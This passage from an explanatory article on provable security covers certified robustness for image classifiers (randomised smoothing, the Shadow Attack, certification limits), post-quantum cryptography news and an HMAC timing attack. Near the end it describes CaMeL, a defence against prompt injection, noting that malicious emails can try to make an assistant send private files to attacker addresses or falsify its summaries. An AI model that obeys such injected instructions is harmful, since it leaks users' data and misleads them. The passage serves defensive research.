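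CIRG recommends continuing to move to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a method quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition and plans to retire the older methods sooner, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST gave no new dates.

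### A break without a published threat model

Part of the urgency comes from a different discovery, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have told the US government but are not publishing their methods. They are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

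Neither the government nor the companies have named an algorithm, so outsiders have to guess what still works. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the government's advice that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one such curve, was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

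If the guesses are correct, the proof for HMAC would still hold, because it does not involve elliptic curves. But the proof assumes that the key is secret, and web browsers commonly use elliptic curves to agree on the keys from which all later secrets in a connection come. An attacker who recovered the HMAC key by breaking this key agreement could compute valid tags without attacking HMAC.

### Classifying a picture through noise

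Certified classifiers offer similar protection against adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that fool ordinary classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version of one method, *randomised smoothing*, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Start with any classifier $f$. To label a picture $x$, make many copies, add fresh random noise to each, run $f$ on all of them and return the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common label, $A$, on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, $B$. Then no change to the picture shorter than

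$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. The length of a change is its $L_2$ norm. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33.

The reason is that the noisy copies of $x$ and those of an altered picture $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap so much that $f$ cannot give very different answers on them. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst $f$ possible, which separates the two labels by a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even with that $f$, the probability of $A$ on the altered picture is at least

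$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the probability of $B$ is at most the same expression with $p_B$ and a plus sign. The two become equal when $\delta$ has length $R$.

This argument depends only on how often $f$ gives each label under noise, so $f$ on its own may be a network that any of the standard attacks defeats. No attack can shrink $R$, even if the attacker knows all of $f$'s parameters and has unlimited computing power. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had no such protection. They seemed strong because attacks on them got stuck.

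### What a radius of 1.16 covers

Take $\sigma=0.5$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, with $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then

$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx 1.16.$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Researchers often test classifiers against an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255. Changing every value by that much moves the picture a distance of $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$, which is outside the guarantee. The attack may still fail, but the theorem doesn't ensure that it will. An attacker limited to about 5.3/255 per value always stays within the guarantee.

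The guarantee also covers raising one of a black pixel's three colour values to its maximum, a distance of 1, but not turning the whole pixel white, a distance of about 1.73. A person might not notice either change.

The same radius gives less protection against changes spread over every pixel when the picture is larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photos, there are 150,528 values, and a radius of 1.16 allows a change of only 0.76/255 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is a general problem for smoothing, because the largest change per value it can certify shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of values.

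More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures.

### Protection against one change at the expense of another

A certificate for one kind of change does not guarantee protection against another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that a classifier sometimes cannot be robust to both, using a simple artificial dataset. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a noisy number whose average is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$.

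One attacker may shift every feature by $2\eta$, which reverses the lean of all the weak features and leaves the strong one almost unchanged. Another may make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature and nothing else. A positive input after the small shifts looks like a negative input after the flip, because in both the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. No classifier can reliably tell the two apart, so against an attacker who can choose either change, every classifier is wrong at least half the time.

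Real images may not behave like this dataset, but Tramèr and Boneh found signs of the same conflict in experiments. Classifiers trained to resist several kinds of change did worse against each kind than classifiers trained against that kind alone. On handwritten digits, classifiers trained with standard methods against three kinds at once were only about 50% accurate under attack. This was partly because the attacks used in training were weak, which led to gradient masking, so better training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

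An operator who knows which changes real attackers make can still use a certificate that covers only those changes. If the operator must defend against every kind of change, guarantees from separate models cannot be combined, because the attacker sees which model is in use and picks the change it handles worst.

### A certificate for the wrong answer

*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein, 2020) introduced the *Shadow Attack*, which misled certified classifiers without contradicting any theorem. The attack makes large changes that look natural, such as a soft shadow or a slight tint over the whole picture. It searches for a change that produces a wrong label while limiting the overall shift in colour, sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and differences between the red, green and blue changes.

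The altered picture lies far outside the original's certified radius. It lies deep inside the region where the classifier gives the wrong label, so most noisy copies of it get that label. The smoothed classifier then returns the wrong label with a large certified radius, often as large as those for unaltered pictures.

The certificate is valid, because small changes to the altered picture would not change its label. But Ghiasi and colleagues showed that an operator cannot treat this stability as evidence that the label is correct. Operators see only the picture they receive. If it has label $B$ and radius $R$, they can conclude that any original within distance $R$ would also have had label $B$. If $B$ is wrong, either the attacker changed the original by more than $R$, or the classifier was already wrong about the original.

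### Certified defences up to 2026

Certified accuracy has risen since 2019. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of a classifier to remove the added noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71% without new training. The method still requires many runs of two large models for every picture.

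Other researchers build networks whose scores provably cannot change faster than the input does. If the highest score leads the next by a margin $m$, no change to the input shorter than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the answer, and calculating this bound takes only one run of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026), by Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson, extended such networks to more than a billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier networks of this type.

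The accuracy that can be proved is still much lower than the accuracy measured in tests. For small colour photos with changes of up to 8/255 per value, Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified about 40% accuracy in 2022. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that kept about 74% accuracy against a strong standard set of attacks. Some of the gap may be due to weaknesses that no attack has yet found, and some is protection that nobody knows how to prove.

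*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the idea to prompt injection. It describes CaMeL, a system with two language models. One receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address found in an email. The guarantee does not depend on either model resisting injections, so the jailbreaks and hijacks that beat trained defences do not defeat it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. A malicious email can still make the assistant's summary of that email false, because a false summary breaks no rule about where data may go.

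### When the assumptions fail

A proof about randomised smoothing assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2023, Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed an example in which the usual program certified that no change within a radius of 1.26 would alter the answer, although a change of length 0.8 did. They also produced false certificates for small colour photos, and proposed a version of smoothing that avoids the problem.

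The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimates too. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that its certificate was wrong. An operator who issues a million certificates this way should expect up to 1,000 false ones.

HMAC has failed in a similar way. Bellare's proof covers an attacker who sees messages and tags, but not one who times the receiver. In 2009, Nate Lawson found that Google's cryptographic library Keyczar compared a submitted tag with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. A tag with a correct first byte therefore took slightly longer to reject, so an attacker could find the bytes one at a time. For a 20-byte tag, this takes at most 5,120 guesses, each repeated often enough to measure the delay, compared with close to $2^{160}$ under the proof's assumptions. Google changed Keyczar to compare all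 20 bytes every time.
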